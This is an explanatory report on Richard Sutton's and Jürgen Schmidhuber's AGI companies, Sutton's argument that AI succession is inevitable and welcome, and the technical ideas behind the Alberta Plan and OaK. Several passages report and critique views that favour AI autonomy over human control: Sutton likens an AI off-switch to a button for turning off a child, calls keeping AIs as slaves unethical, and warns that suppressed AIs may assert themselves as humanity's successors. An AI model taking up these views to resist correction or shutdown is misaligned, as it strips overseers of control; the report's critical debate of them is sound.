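# AGI Startups Led by Researchers Who Welcome AI Succession: Sutton, Schmidhuber and Their Companies

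## The people, the companies and the word "succession"

Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber are computer scientists whose research underlies much of modern artificial intelligence. Both expect machines to replace humans as the leading intelligence, and both have said that people need not fear this. Both have also worked in independent companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Sutton has worked at Keen Technologies and, since July 2026, at Oak Lab, and Schmidhuber has worked at NNAISENSE. All three companies are tiny compared with frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models.

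Sutton's field is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical signal called reward. He studied psychology at Stanford and then computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where Andrew Barto supervised him. They developed much of the field's theory from the 1980s on, wrote its standard textbook in 1998 and shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's entry *Richard Sutton*, he joined the University of Alberta in 2003 and headed an Edmonton branch of DeepMind with two colleagues from 2017 until it closed in 2023. Outside his field he is best known for "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay arguing that methods that scale with computing power eventually outperform those that rely on human knowledge.

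Schmidhuber works on neural networks, programs built from many simple connected units. His laboratory developed Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), a network that can carry information across long sequences such as speech or text. He has been scientific director of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory in Lugano, since 1995, and moved to King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia in 2021. KAUST, his employer, credits him in its profile *Jürgen Schmidhuber* with laying foundations of generative AI in 1990 and 1991. According to the profile, he has wanted since his mid-teens to build a self-improving AI that surpasses human intelligence, and then to step back.

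### Who led which company

John Carmack, the programmer behind the games Doom and Quake, founded Keen Technologies in 2022. The Logic (2023) reported in September 2023 that Sutton would join Keen, which then had five people. He kept his Alberta posts, and Amii (2023), the Alberta research institute he advises, said the partners aimed for a genuine AI prototype by 2030. Amii's profile *Richard S. Sutton* lists him as a research scientist at Keen, and the slides of Keen Technologies' *Research Directions* list six researchers, including him and Carmack. Carmack led Keen, and Sutton's statements in those years about the future of humanity were not company policy.

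That changed on 13 July 2026, when Sutton and his former doctoral student Khurram Javed announced that they were leaving to start Oak Lab. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* (2026) and BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026) covered the move the next day. Sutton is a co-founder of Oak Lab, so his opinions bear on it much more directly than they did on Keen.

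Sources disagree about whether Schmidhuber is still president of NNAISENSE, which he co-founded in 2014. CERN's biography, *Schmidhuber, Jürgen*, calls him the company's chief scientist and gives its aim as "the first practical general purpose AI". KAUST still lists him as co-founder, president and chief scientist, but the European Commission's biography, *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, now calls him "co-founder and former president". The most likely explanation is that KAUST's entry is out of date, though neither biography gives the year he stopped being president.

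| Person | Role | Organisation | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Professor of computing science | University of Alberta | From August 2003 | The Canadian Encyclopedia |
| Sutton | Joint head of the Edmonton branch | DeepMind | 2017 to 2023 | The Canadian Encyclopedia |
| Carmack | Founder and leader | Keen Technologies | From 2022 | Amii |
| Sutton | Research scientist | Keen Technologies | 2023 to July 2026 | Amii; The Next Web |
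| Javed | Researcher | Keen Technologies | Until July 2026 | Keen Technologies; BetaKit |
| Sutton and Javed | Co-founders | Oak Lab | From July 2026 | The Next Web |
| Schmidhuber | Scientific director | IDSIA | From 1995 | KAUST |
| Schmidhuber | Co-founder; former president | NNAISENSE | From 2014; end of presidency unknown | KAUST; European Commission |
| Schmidhuber | Director of the AI Initiative | KAUST | From 2021 | KAUST |

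### Predicting, accepting and preferring succession

Succession means that AI systems, or humans heavily augmented by AI, take over the leading role in the world from humans. The definition leaves open whether everyone else dies out, lives on comfortably without much say, or merges with the machines.

It also leaves open what anyone thinks of the prospect, and three attitudes are easy to confuse. The first is to predict succession and want to stop it. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI risk, is close to this. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) lists him as putting the chance of human extinction from uncontrolled superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability across most tasks) at 50%. He also signed the 2023 statement calling for reducing that risk to be a global priority.

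People can accept succession without being enthusiastic about it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to end up ruling over people. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he thought it much better than everyone dying.

Other people would choose succession if they could. Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, argues that the purpose of developing AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*.

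From here on, "successionist" means someone who regards succession as good or acceptable. Faggella fits this definition, Teslo's acquaintance barely does, and Hinton does not. Other writers define the term differently. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a definition from Vox under which successionists see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world even if it meant human extinction. Torres objects that this excludes the many technologists who reject rule by AI but want transformed, machine-merged descendants of themselves to displace ordinary humans. Including augmented humans in the definition of succession partly answers that objection. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines a newer term, "handoverism", as the belief that humanity *should* give control to an all-powerful AI.

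Some definitions combine forecast and approval. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, for instance, describes ideologies that frame the replacement of humanity as some mix of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". But whether something will happen and whether it would be good are separate questions. Fisher and Severini (2025) make a similar point about AGI in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that whether AGI will transform society comes logically before whether the transformation would help or harm. They add that believing in the transformation creates pressure to get there first. So a prediction alone may change how a company behaves, even if no one in it welcomes the result.

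In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called succession inevitable and said it could turn out well or badly. He also encouraged people to think positively about it and to be proud of bringing it about, though he said change should be voluntary, not imposed. So he at least accepts succession, and his encouragement of pride suggests some preference for it. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an investor asked whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton answered. The two statements are compatible, since people could lose the leading role and still matter, but they give very different impressions. Schmidhuber's forecast of AI spreading beyond humanity raises the same question of whether he predicts, accepts or prefers succession.

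### How reinforcement learning works, and when learning stops

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by interacting with its surroundings. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or the position on a game board, and takes an action. It then receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The goal is to maximize total reward over time, so a good agent will sometimes accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Learning changes the agent's weights, the adjustable numbers in its neural network that store what it has learned.

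The difficulty is that an action's consequences may appear only much later. Sutton and Barto's main answer was temporal-difference learning, in which the agent uses each new prediction to correct the previous one. Suppose the agent estimates 10 points of future reward from its present position. It acts, receives 1 point, and estimates 12 more from the new position. The first estimate should have been closer to 13, so the error is 3. The algorithm multiplies this error by a small number called the step size and adjusts the weights by the result. With a step size of 0.1, the old estimate rises from 10 to about 10.3. (The example leaves out the discount that most systems apply to distant rewards.) No teacher has to supply the right answer. In a 2017 interview quoted in The Canadian Encyclopedia, Sutton described the method as learning "by trial and error, during normal interaction with the world".

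The last part of that description sets Sutton apart from most of the industry. Frontier laboratories also use reinforcement learning, and Amadori and colleagues credit a version based on human feedback with making conversational AI possible. But the laboratories use it during training, then normally freeze the model's weights and release it. The released model can use new information from a user as long as the text stays in the conversation or in a saved note, but its weights don't change. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he finds it odd to expect PhD-level expertise from a system that has stopped learning.

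In continual learning, a model's weights keep changing during use. If a user corrected an assistant on Monday, the assistant itself would be slightly different on Tuesday. Two copies with different owners would gradually diverge. In *The Oak Architecture* (2025), Sutton proposes a design in which "all of its components learn continually".

The distinction between the two kinds of system is not absolute. Javed pointed out to Sequoia Capital that the coding tool Cursor already updates its autocomplete model from use, though in large batches pooled from many users. Updating a whole network from one example at a time tends to erase what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says it is "totally curable" with the right algorithm, and he and Javed hope to show this in the next couple of years.

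### Five safety markers

Five observable signs, the safety markers, are a better basis for comparing companies than their researchers' views on the long-term future, which are a poor guide to how a company runs its laboratory.

- A published policy. If a company writes down in advance which dangers it will watch for and what it will do about them, outsiders can check its later conduct against the text. Amadori and colleagues cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk, which mention biological and cyber weapons as red lines.

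- Safety staff or research. Salaries and researchers' time cost money, so this is harder to fake than a document. The clearest case is work on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Work that makes learning more stable is a murkier case, because it may serve safety and also make the system more capable.

- Outside testing. Evaluators from another organisation have less reason to overlook bad results. Their findings hold best for a frozen model, since the weights they tested are the weights that people go on using. With a continual learner they have tested the system as it was that day.

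- Public commitments. A promise to governments or to other companies makes backing out embarrassing, at least. Vague ones are worth less. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 extinction statement, which did not oblige them to do anything in particular.

- Leaders' statements. Talk is cheap, so this is the weakest marker for a large company. It counts for more in a small one, where few people stand between a founder's opinions and the work. Sutton has spoken about human control quite directly. In a Wall Street Journal passage reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He was at Keen at the time, though, and not running it.

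Most of the markers will probably be blank for companies this small, but that mostly isn't good evidence of neglect. Publishing nothing suggests carelessness only to the extent that a careful company would have published something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of careless five-person laboratories publish nothing about safety, and that 80% of careful ones also publish nothing because they have no product, no spare staff and nothing for an evaluator to test. Someone who starts at even odds and learns that such a laboratory has published nothing should raise the probability of carelessness from 50% to about 53%. If the figures for frontier laboratories were 90% and 5%, the same evidence would raise it to about 95%.

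Keen and Oak Lab both look like the first case. Keen described its work as "Research, not product" in its slides. BetaKit reported in July 2026 that Oak Lab was in its earliest stages, and Javed told Sequoia Capital that the company would start small and grow slowly to "maybe a handful or two or three" people. Silence should count for more once a company releases a system or takes on customers, because by then a careful company would have something to report. A founder who argues in public against human control of AI is not silent, however small the company is.

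## Sutton's argument that AI will succeed humanity

Sutton's case against human control of AI begins with a forecast. Near the end of his September 2025 interview with Patel, he gave four reasons to expect succession:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
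3. They will not stop at human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. Patel agreed with all four points and the conclusion, so they spent the rest of the conversation discussing how people should feel about it. Sutton made the same four points that month in a keynote at a Shanghai conference, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

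### How strong the premises are

The point about government is true today, but countries could halt work on superintelligence without agreeing on how to run the world. The few able to build it would only have to agree on the halt. Governments with little else in common have made such agreements before, for example to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The essay *Keep the Future Human* takes this view. It warns that AI itself will win an unchecked race towards ever more powerful systems, and argues that people can still choose otherwise through their governments.

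In Sutton's defence, a ban has to hold everywhere and indefinitely, because a single success anywhere defeats it. Cheap computing makes a ban harder to police, and Sutton is trying to make AI much cheaper to run. He and Javed discussed with Sequoia Capital their goal of running a trillion-parameter model on 20 watts, about the power of a small light bulb. Javed said that current memory technology rules this out, but he thought it possible in five to ten years. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but they would have little chance of finding a machine that uses so little power.

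Researchers will probably figure out intelligence eventually, since brains show that physical systems can be intelligent. In March 2025 Sutton put the chance of human-like AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*. In July 2026 he told reporters that the industry's median estimate was 2040, but that the actual date could be ten years earlier or twenty years later (Jin 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, in Chinese).

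There is also no obvious reason for progress to stop at human level. Patel pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaGo could beat any human at Go, and that its successor AlphaZero could beat AlphaGo every time. People might still decide to stop, but that depends on whether governments can act together, which is the subject of the first premise. The second and third premises are mostly about what is technically possible, so only the first supports the claim that nobody will prevent AI succession.

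The premise about power is the most doubtful. It is often false among humans, since the cleverest people rarely run governments or own the most property. Power also comes from law, inheritance, allies and armies. Sutton could reply that differences in intelligence between people are tiny compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on human decisions. This reply is persuasive if the gap between AI and humans becomes very large. But humans are in a stronger position than chimpanzees were, because humans build AI, can influence what it wants and will own everything when it arrives.

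Sutton follows John McCarthy, a founder of AI, in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Resources and power help with almost any goal, so a very intelligent agent with goals of its own would probably try to get them. A system without goals of its own would gain nothing for itself, however capable, and its owner would take the benefits. Sutton's premise therefore depends on people building AIs that pursue their own goals and then letting them keep the resources and power they gain.

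Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, challenged this way of thinking at a Toronto conference in 2023. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Agüera y Arcas objected to equating intelligence with a place in a dominance hierarchy and said that history has "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed and said he aimed to find approaches that avoid dominance.

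Sutton could agree about extermination, since succession doesn't require it. The historical claim is weaker than it sounds, though, because humans have driven many species extinct unintentionally, by taking over their habitat. It is harder to see how he can reject dominance hierarchies and also hold that power goes to whoever is most intelligent. He may mean that the most intelligent will gain power but need not use it to dominate. That would be a hope about how AIs will behave, and none of the four premises supports it.

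### Whether succession is inevitable

If all four premises hold, some form of succession probably follows, partly because Sutton's conclusion covers so many outcomes. Succession to "AI-enabled, augmented humans" might include a few thousand people keeping AI firmly under their control and using it to run everything, or most people gradually merging with machines. A world in which AIs govern and people have no say would also count as succession. This breadth makes the forecast more likely to come true but less informative, because these outcomes would differ greatly for someone with no augmentation and no shares in an AI company.

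"Inevitable" is too strong in any case, because four plausible premises may not all be true. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. If the premise about power has only a 60% chance, the figure falls to about 44%. These figures are not the full probability of succession, which could still happen if a premise failed, since a united world government might choose it.

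The forecast also has no deadline, so no evidence from the next few decades could refute it. According to Rifat, the speakers at the Toronto session agreed that technological progress can look inevitable, but that history is full of unforeseen downturns, so individual decisions can matter. That seems a better description than the one Sutton gave Patel. His premises support something like the claim that AI succession is likely in the long run unless governments act together to prevent it.

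James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, objects more generally to talk of inevitability. In an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he argues that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. He adds that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. Sutton can fairly answer that a forecast may be correct even if the forecaster benefits from it, and that he held these views well before he had his own company. But the pressure that Fisher and Severini describe applies here too, since researchers who believe the forecast may help make it true.

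### From replication to design

Sutton also argues from the point of view of the universe that succession should be welcomed. *外滩大会* (Li, 2025), a Chinese report of the Shanghai keynote, lists Sutton's four ages of the universe as particles, stars, replicators and design. Replicators are living things, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. For instance, parents produce intelligent children but can't explain how intelligence works.

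Design is different, Sutton told Patel, because designers understand what they make and can therefore change it in new ways and at different speeds. People already design buildings and tools. With AI, they are designing things that can design, and future AIs may come entirely from other AIs. He wants people to take pride in this achievement. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) introduces his first large public talk after the Turing Award, which he had given earlier with "The Age of Design" in its title.

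None of this follows from the forecast, since the four premises would be just as true if succession went horribly. The four ages don't show that succession is good either, because they only put events in order, and later events can be worse. The sun, for example, will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. To conclude that succession is good, Sutton needs a further premise, such as that designed things are more valuable than replicated ones or that more intelligent beings make better use of the world.

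Grilo (2023), in *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?*, raises the second possibility. He asks whether more intelligent agents would do better than humans if moral realism is true, meaning that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. Perhaps a superintelligence would discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones, but it could discover them without caring about them.

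Sutton hasn't developed this argument, and he would have trouble doing so, since he asked Patel whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. Disagreement doesn't prove that there are none. Yet in a June 2025 lecture in Singapore he predicted that the outcome of AI development would be an "unalloyed good" for the world, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). Three months later he told Patel that bad outcomes were possible, a position that is easier to defend.

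Sutton's contrast between replication and design is also less reassuring than the word "design" suggests. He told Sequoia Capital that nobody can specify the right abstractions for an agent in advance, because they depend on the world it lives in and it has to learn them. OaK, his proposed agent design, works this way. Its designers would understand the learning rules but not necessarily what the agent had learned, which puts them in a position somewhat like a parent's. Unlike parents, they could still change the rules deliberately, so the contrast retains some force.

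### AI as offspring

Sutton says people can choose to see these designed minds as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or decide that they are "not us" and be horrified. He admitted to Patel that it is odd to call this a choice when people feel so strongly about it. In an older University of Alberta interview, *Unexpected insights from an AI rock star*, he more mildly describes AI as a natural continuation of what humans are.

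Children resemble their parents partly through biology and partly through upbringing. An AI has no human biology, so any resemblance to people has to come from what it learns. The language models that Sutton criticises learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so by this measure they are more like humanity's children than the agents he wants to build. An agent that learned only from its own experience might have much less in common with people.

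Upbringing could narrow the gap between AIs and human offspring. Javed told Sequoia Capital that an agent's experience should include exposure to human culture. In the July 2026 interview with Jin, Sutton described a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, a joint project of his non-profit Openmind Research Institute and a Chinese company. The robots there are supposed to learn by trial and error over months, as toddlers do. He hopes that, if raised carefully, they will join human society and serve it. The offspring analogy is much more convincing for a robot raised among people than for an AI that manages internet traffic, another of Sutton's examples of a system that could learn from experience.

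He also warns against "entitlement", the feeling that because humans were here first, things should always go well for them. The warning is reasonable if it means that one species on one planet has no special right to decide what happens across the universe. But someone who wants to keep their home, their legal rights and some say in government is claiming far less, and Sutton doesn't distinguish between the two claims in his warning.

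The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that even a kind superintelligence would be a disaster for people (Meckien 2024, *Why We Shouldn't Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines*). He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which a person is unfree whenever somebody else could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. A well-treated pet is unfree in this sense. Sparrow's objection applies even to succession by friendly AIs, so Sutton can't answer it by predicting that AIs will be friendly. His most promising answer is that most people already live under powers they don't control.

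### Earlier versions of the argument

Sutton had been moving towards that answer for several years. Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022) summarises an April 2022 talk in which he said that researchers should aim to understand intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence. He compared this to the rise of human life on Earth and stressed that it was important to accept the change. The words "or become" show that he was already including augmented humans.

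In 2023 Sutton gave a talk on succession for the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In Toronto, he discussed the moral status of AI. Rifat reports that he called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. He thought some AIs should be more like citizens than tools, but not systems such as self-driving cars. He warned that if people tried to suppress AIs, the AIs might eventually assert their place as humanity's "successors".

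In August 2024 Daniel Faggella interviewed Sutton for a podcast series on worthy successors. Faggella titled the episode *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, which is close to what Sutton told Patel a year later.

### Patel's objections

Patel was willing to think of AIs as a future generation of humanity, but he didn't find this very comforting. He said that Nazis were human too, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing them power. He also worried that AI might gain great power quickly, before people fully understood it. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over nation states or atom bombs. He added that he is open to change because he thinks the current state of the world is pretty bad.

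Patel then brought up Russia in the early 1900s. Someone living under the tsar had good reason to want change, but Patel would have wanted details before supporting a change like the Bolshevik Revolution. This seems right, because a bad present is a reason to take risks only if the alternatives are likely to be better. And even if most people lack influence, a few thousand AI researchers have much more than everyone else, and Sutton is one of the best known of them.

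He next argued for modesty, saying that people should work on their own goals because they have much more control over their own lives and families than over the long-term future. Insisting that the whole future go a particular way is "kind of aggressive", he said, and leads to conflict with people who want something else. Many wars have begun that way. But people who build a successor to humanity are also working on their own goal, and that goal affects everyone.

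A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* argues that if everyone pursues their own desires, succession happens anyway, because AI researchers get the powerful AI they wanted. Sutton's advice to stick to local goals therefore favours the people whose local goal is to build AI.

Patel suggested that developers could aim for something more modest, as good parents do when they try to raise a son who is honest and refuses to do harm, but don't plan for him to become president. Sutton partly agreed. After asking whether universal values exist, he said that people might teach general principles, and he asked that change be voluntary. He also expected the children to end up with values that seem strange to their parents.

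Forethought, whose newsletter discusses handing decisions over to AI, offers a fuller defence on this last point. It argues that human values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway and that the default future is likely to be poor in many respects, so a handover only has to be better than that. It also suggests a deal in which current values govern the nearby region of space and AIs pursue whatever is most valuable far away. This would answer the charge of entitlement, since people would keep their home and give up their claim to the rest. But Forethought is discussing AIs that pursue the good, while Patel's worry is about how to get such AIs.

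Sutton's condition that change be voluntary is his most important concession, but he said very little about it. It is hard to see how succession can be both inevitable and voluntary. Perhaps each step is voluntary, although nobody chooses the overall result. For example, one company might let an AI manage its warehouses to save money, its competitors might follow, and after thirty years people might make few important decisions, although nobody had forced them to give up control. The LessWrong commenter notes that people could gradually lose power this way without any violation of their property rights.

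Sutton's "voluntary" condition offers people little protection if it requires only that each transaction be voluntary. For the condition to let humanity refuse the outcome as a whole, people would need some way to decide together and enforce the decision. Sutton's first premise is that no such way exists, and he opposes most attempts to create one.

### Cooperation instead of control

Sutton's alternative to centralised control is what he calls decentralised cooperation. According to NUS News, he said in the Singapore lecture that many calls for AI safety are really calls for centralised control. He worries that a central authority would take too much power and abuse it, or would smother everything in bureaucracy. He also thinks that control driven by fear would turn people and AIs who could have lived together peacefully into enemies. In the abstract of another lecture, *The future of AI*,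 Sutton describes the politics of AI as parallel to the politics of people.

Sutton accepts some rules. According to Li, he told the Shanghai audience that language and money allow people with different aims to work together, and that institutions such as markets and governments encourage cooperation and punish those who do damage. But he opposes forcing AIs to share human goals, which he regards as "us versus them" thinking. He seems to want AIs to live roughly as people do, free to have their own aims and liable for the harm they cause. In Singapore he said that people should change the world AIs live in, rather than the AIs themselves, so that AIs find it rational to cooperate.

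This also explains his hostility to the safety movement. He told the Shanghai conference that organisations and people who benefit from fear of AI are stoking it. He told BetaKit that he dislikes the term "AI safety" and that the "doomers" are out of line, although he said he would not work on military AI. He most fears that AI will become a scapegoat for the world's problems. He thinks the danger comes from people who believe everything a chatbot tells them, people who build weapons, and people who would use safety as a reason to take control.

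Openmind, which Sutton co-founded in 2023, is his attempt to practise decentralisation. It gives away its research so that no country can control the results, and Sutton told Jin that sharing knowledge reduces the risk of misuse. Bryan Low, who moderated the Singapore discussion, pointed out that others want to develop AI privately for safety, and Sutton acknowledged that people have opposing intuitions about this. Publishing a method stops one government or company from monopolising it, but also gives it to anyone who wants to do harm with it. Which effect is larger depends on the technology, so Sutton's general preference for openness can't settle the question.

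The larger difficulty is that if power flows to the most intelligent, as Sutton forecasts, human institutions will eventually be weaker than the AIs they are supposed to restrain. People cooperate partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore everybody else, and governments can punish harm because they are stronger than most of those who cause it. Cooperation that works among rough equals may not last once AIs are far more powerful than people.

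Sutton's best answer is that there would be many AIs, which could restrain one another. He told Sequoia Capital that he expects a single design but many minds. Javed added that two equally complex systems could never fully model each other, so no system could learn everything. Sutton also told Patel that an AI which sends out copies of itself and later reabsorbs what they have learned might also take in viruses or hidden goals. If he is right, one giant mind would be hard to hold together, and AIs would need rules for dealing with each other. But humans would benefit only if those rules covered them too, since powers that restrain one another can still harm outsiders, as human states do with cattle.

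### "Humans will become irrelevant?"

Alfred Lin, a partner at Sequoia, asked Sutton this question after asking what would happen if everything went right with Oak Lab. Sutton had answered that success would mean "sort of true intelligence" and that it was hard to imagine exactly what would follow. After Sutton's flat denial, Lin said that Sequoia didn't believe it either, and Sutton added that the world would become more exciting and interesting for humans. He then said, before the conversation moved on, that large language models might be the ones at risk.

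In a Wall Street Journal essay, David A. Price counts Sutton among the "cheerful apocalyptics", along with Google co-founder Larry Page. According to the excerpt in Slashdot, Page contended that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. Futurism describes the group as fairly relaxed about machines subjugating, replacing or wiping out humanity. This description groups together three very different outcomes, and Sutton has talked since at least 2023 about people and AIs living together peacefully.

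So the answer to Lin is probably sincere, and Sutton's remarks to Patel about local goals help reconcile it with the forecast. If people's families and goals are enough to make a life matter today, they could still be enough in a world that AIs run. Lin may also have been asking about the years just after Oak Lab succeeds, whereas the forecast has no date.

But Lin was asking about humans in general, and Sutton left out what he had told Patel about where power would go. An investor who heard only the Sequoia interview would not learn that Sutton thinks succession is inevitable. Sutton told Jin he was raising money for Oak Lab that summer, which gave him a reason to be brief. His fundraising doesn't make the answer dishonest, but it does make it weaker evidence of what he believes than the longer account he gave Patel before he had a company to fund.

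His statements about whether AIs should serve people conflict more directly. In Toronto he said that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, but in July 2026 he said he hoped that robots would care for the elderly and serve human society. He might mean that they would serve the way nurses and teachers do, by choice and for some reward of their own. Then they could also refuse, and Sutton hasn't explained what would happen to the people who depended on them.

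## The Alberta Plan and the OaK architecture

Sutton's forecast of succession doesn't depend on any particular kind of AI, but he has a definite view of how to build AI. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which he wrote with his University of Alberta colleagues Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, sets out a five-to-ten-year plan with twelve steps towards that goal. The eleventh step is OaK, short for "Options and Knowledge", which Sutton has presented in a series of talks since 2025.

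The agent in the Plan has nothing to learn from except its own observations, actions and rewards. It has four parts:

- Perception turns past experience into a summary of the present situation, called the state.
- Reactive policies choose actions from the state.
- Value functions estimate how much reward will follow.
- A transition model predicts what an action will lead to, which lets the agent plan by imagining outcomes.

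The first three parts run at every time step. Planning runs in the background, because it is slow and the agent sometimes has to act before it finishes. The Alberta Plan compares this to a chess player who makes a waiting move until she is sure of a better one.

Unlike most AI research, the Alberta Plan commits to agents that learn from ordinary experience, without prepared training sets or human help, and that learn continually, running the same algorithms at every moment. The Plan calls this second principle "temporal uniformity" and acknowledges that exceptions may sometimes be necessary.

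### A world bigger than the agent

The main argument for learning that never stops is what Javed and Sutton call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is obvious, since the world contains many other agents. An agent can't store the right response to every situation, so it has to rely on approximations, and an approximation that works well in one part of the world will work badly in another. A delivery robot with only enough memory for one neighbourhood's shortcuts should replace them when it moves to a new neighbourhood. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the agent's task as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information.

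*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that bigger computers would solve this problem. It treats the agent as part of the environment it is learning about, which constrains the agent however much capacity it has. Earlier mathematical versions of the hypothesis instead put an explicit limit on the agent, and that limit can be arbitrary.

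Simulation is another possible solution. Sonya Huang, who interviewed Sutton and Javed for Sequoia, pointed out that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulators, with good results. Javed answered that engineers have to build the simulator, then repeatedly find and fix the ways it differs from real roads. He said nobody could generate the right artificial data for a drone that navigates by echolocation without first becoming an expert on echolocation, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights. He and Sutton don't object to an agent learning in a simulator it has built itself, because the agent can correct the simulator when a prediction turns out to be wrong.

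The hypothesis is hard to dispute, but it is less clear that an agent's weights have to keep changing, since a frozen model can also rely on saved notes. Javed accepted that notes can hold some knowledge, but he thinks some changes go too deep for them. He cited people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet. This is good evidence that deep relearning is sometimes necessary. How often an AI system would need it depends on the job. An assistant that answers questions about tax law may need it much less than a robot whose joints are wearing out.

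### The twelve steps

The Alberta Plan's strategy is to solve each difficulty in the simplest setting where it arises before moving to a harder setting.

- Steps 1 and 2 deal with representation, meaning the features that an agent uses to describe its situation. In step 1 researchers supply a fixed set of features and the agent learns which ones matter. In step 2 it also builds new features by combining old ones, and throws out poor ones to make room.

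- Steps 3 to 6 carry these methods over to reinforcement learning. The agent learns to predict many kinds of signal, such as its battery level, and then to choose actions. From step 5 it aims for a high average reward, which suits an agent whose life isn't divided into separate games.

- Steps 7 to 9 add planning with a learned model of the world. Step 8 should produce the first complete prototype, though its model would predict only one time step ahead. The authors expect it to be "weak and limited in many ways".

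- Steps 10 and 11 let the agent think in larger units, such as making breakfast, instead of single movements. Step 11 is OaK.

- Step 12 is "intelligence amplification", in which an agent improves the decisions of another agent, human or machine. The authors imagine first an "exo-cerebellum" that mainly supplies predictions, and later an "exo-cortex" that also plans. This is the part of the Plan closest to the AI-augmented humans in Sutton's forecast.

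The order of the steps is only a suggestion. Researchers can't build a complete system without the right components, but they can't know exactly which components it needs until they have built one. The Alberta Plan therefore calls for working on both at once and expects some wasted effort.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that step two is "almost the most important because it unlocks everything else". He called it "continual deep learning", though its title in the Plan is "Supervised feature finding". The two descriptions are compatible because a deep network builds its features in its inner layers, and it can't keep learning unless it keeps building good ones. The later steps all rely on this ability. Steps 3 and 4 explicitly repeat the earlier work in harder settings, and an agent that couldn't update its model of the world would plan with an increasingly outdated one.

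Continual deep learning suffers from both catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn anything new. Sutton has proposed a remedy for each.

### A separate step size for every weight

Forgetting happens because a network stores many pieces of knowledge in the same weights. When it learns from a new example, it adjusts all the weights that contributed to the error, including those that older knowledge depends on. In the simplest kind of network, which just multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the rule for each weight is:

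change in weight = step size × error × input

Sutton's remedy for forgetting is to give every weight its own step size. Most would be tiny, so that a new example changes only the weights where change is useful. Suppose the error is 2 and two weights both have an input of 1. If the first weight has a step size of 0.1 and the second has a step size of 0.001, the first moves by 0.2 and the second by only 0.002, so whatever the second weight stored is still there.

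Nobody could set a trillion step sizes by hand, so the network has to learn them too. Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, introduced an algorithm for this called Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta, or IDBD. For each weight it keeps two extra numbers. One is β, the natural logarithm of the step size. The other is h, a fading record of the weight's recent changes. At every example, IDBD does the following:

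1. Add θ × error × input × h to β. Here θ is a small constant that the researcher chooses.
2. Set the step size to e^β, which is always positive.
3. Change the weight by step size × error × input, as before.
4. Multiply h by (1 − step size × input²), or by zero if that is negative, and add the latest change in the weight.

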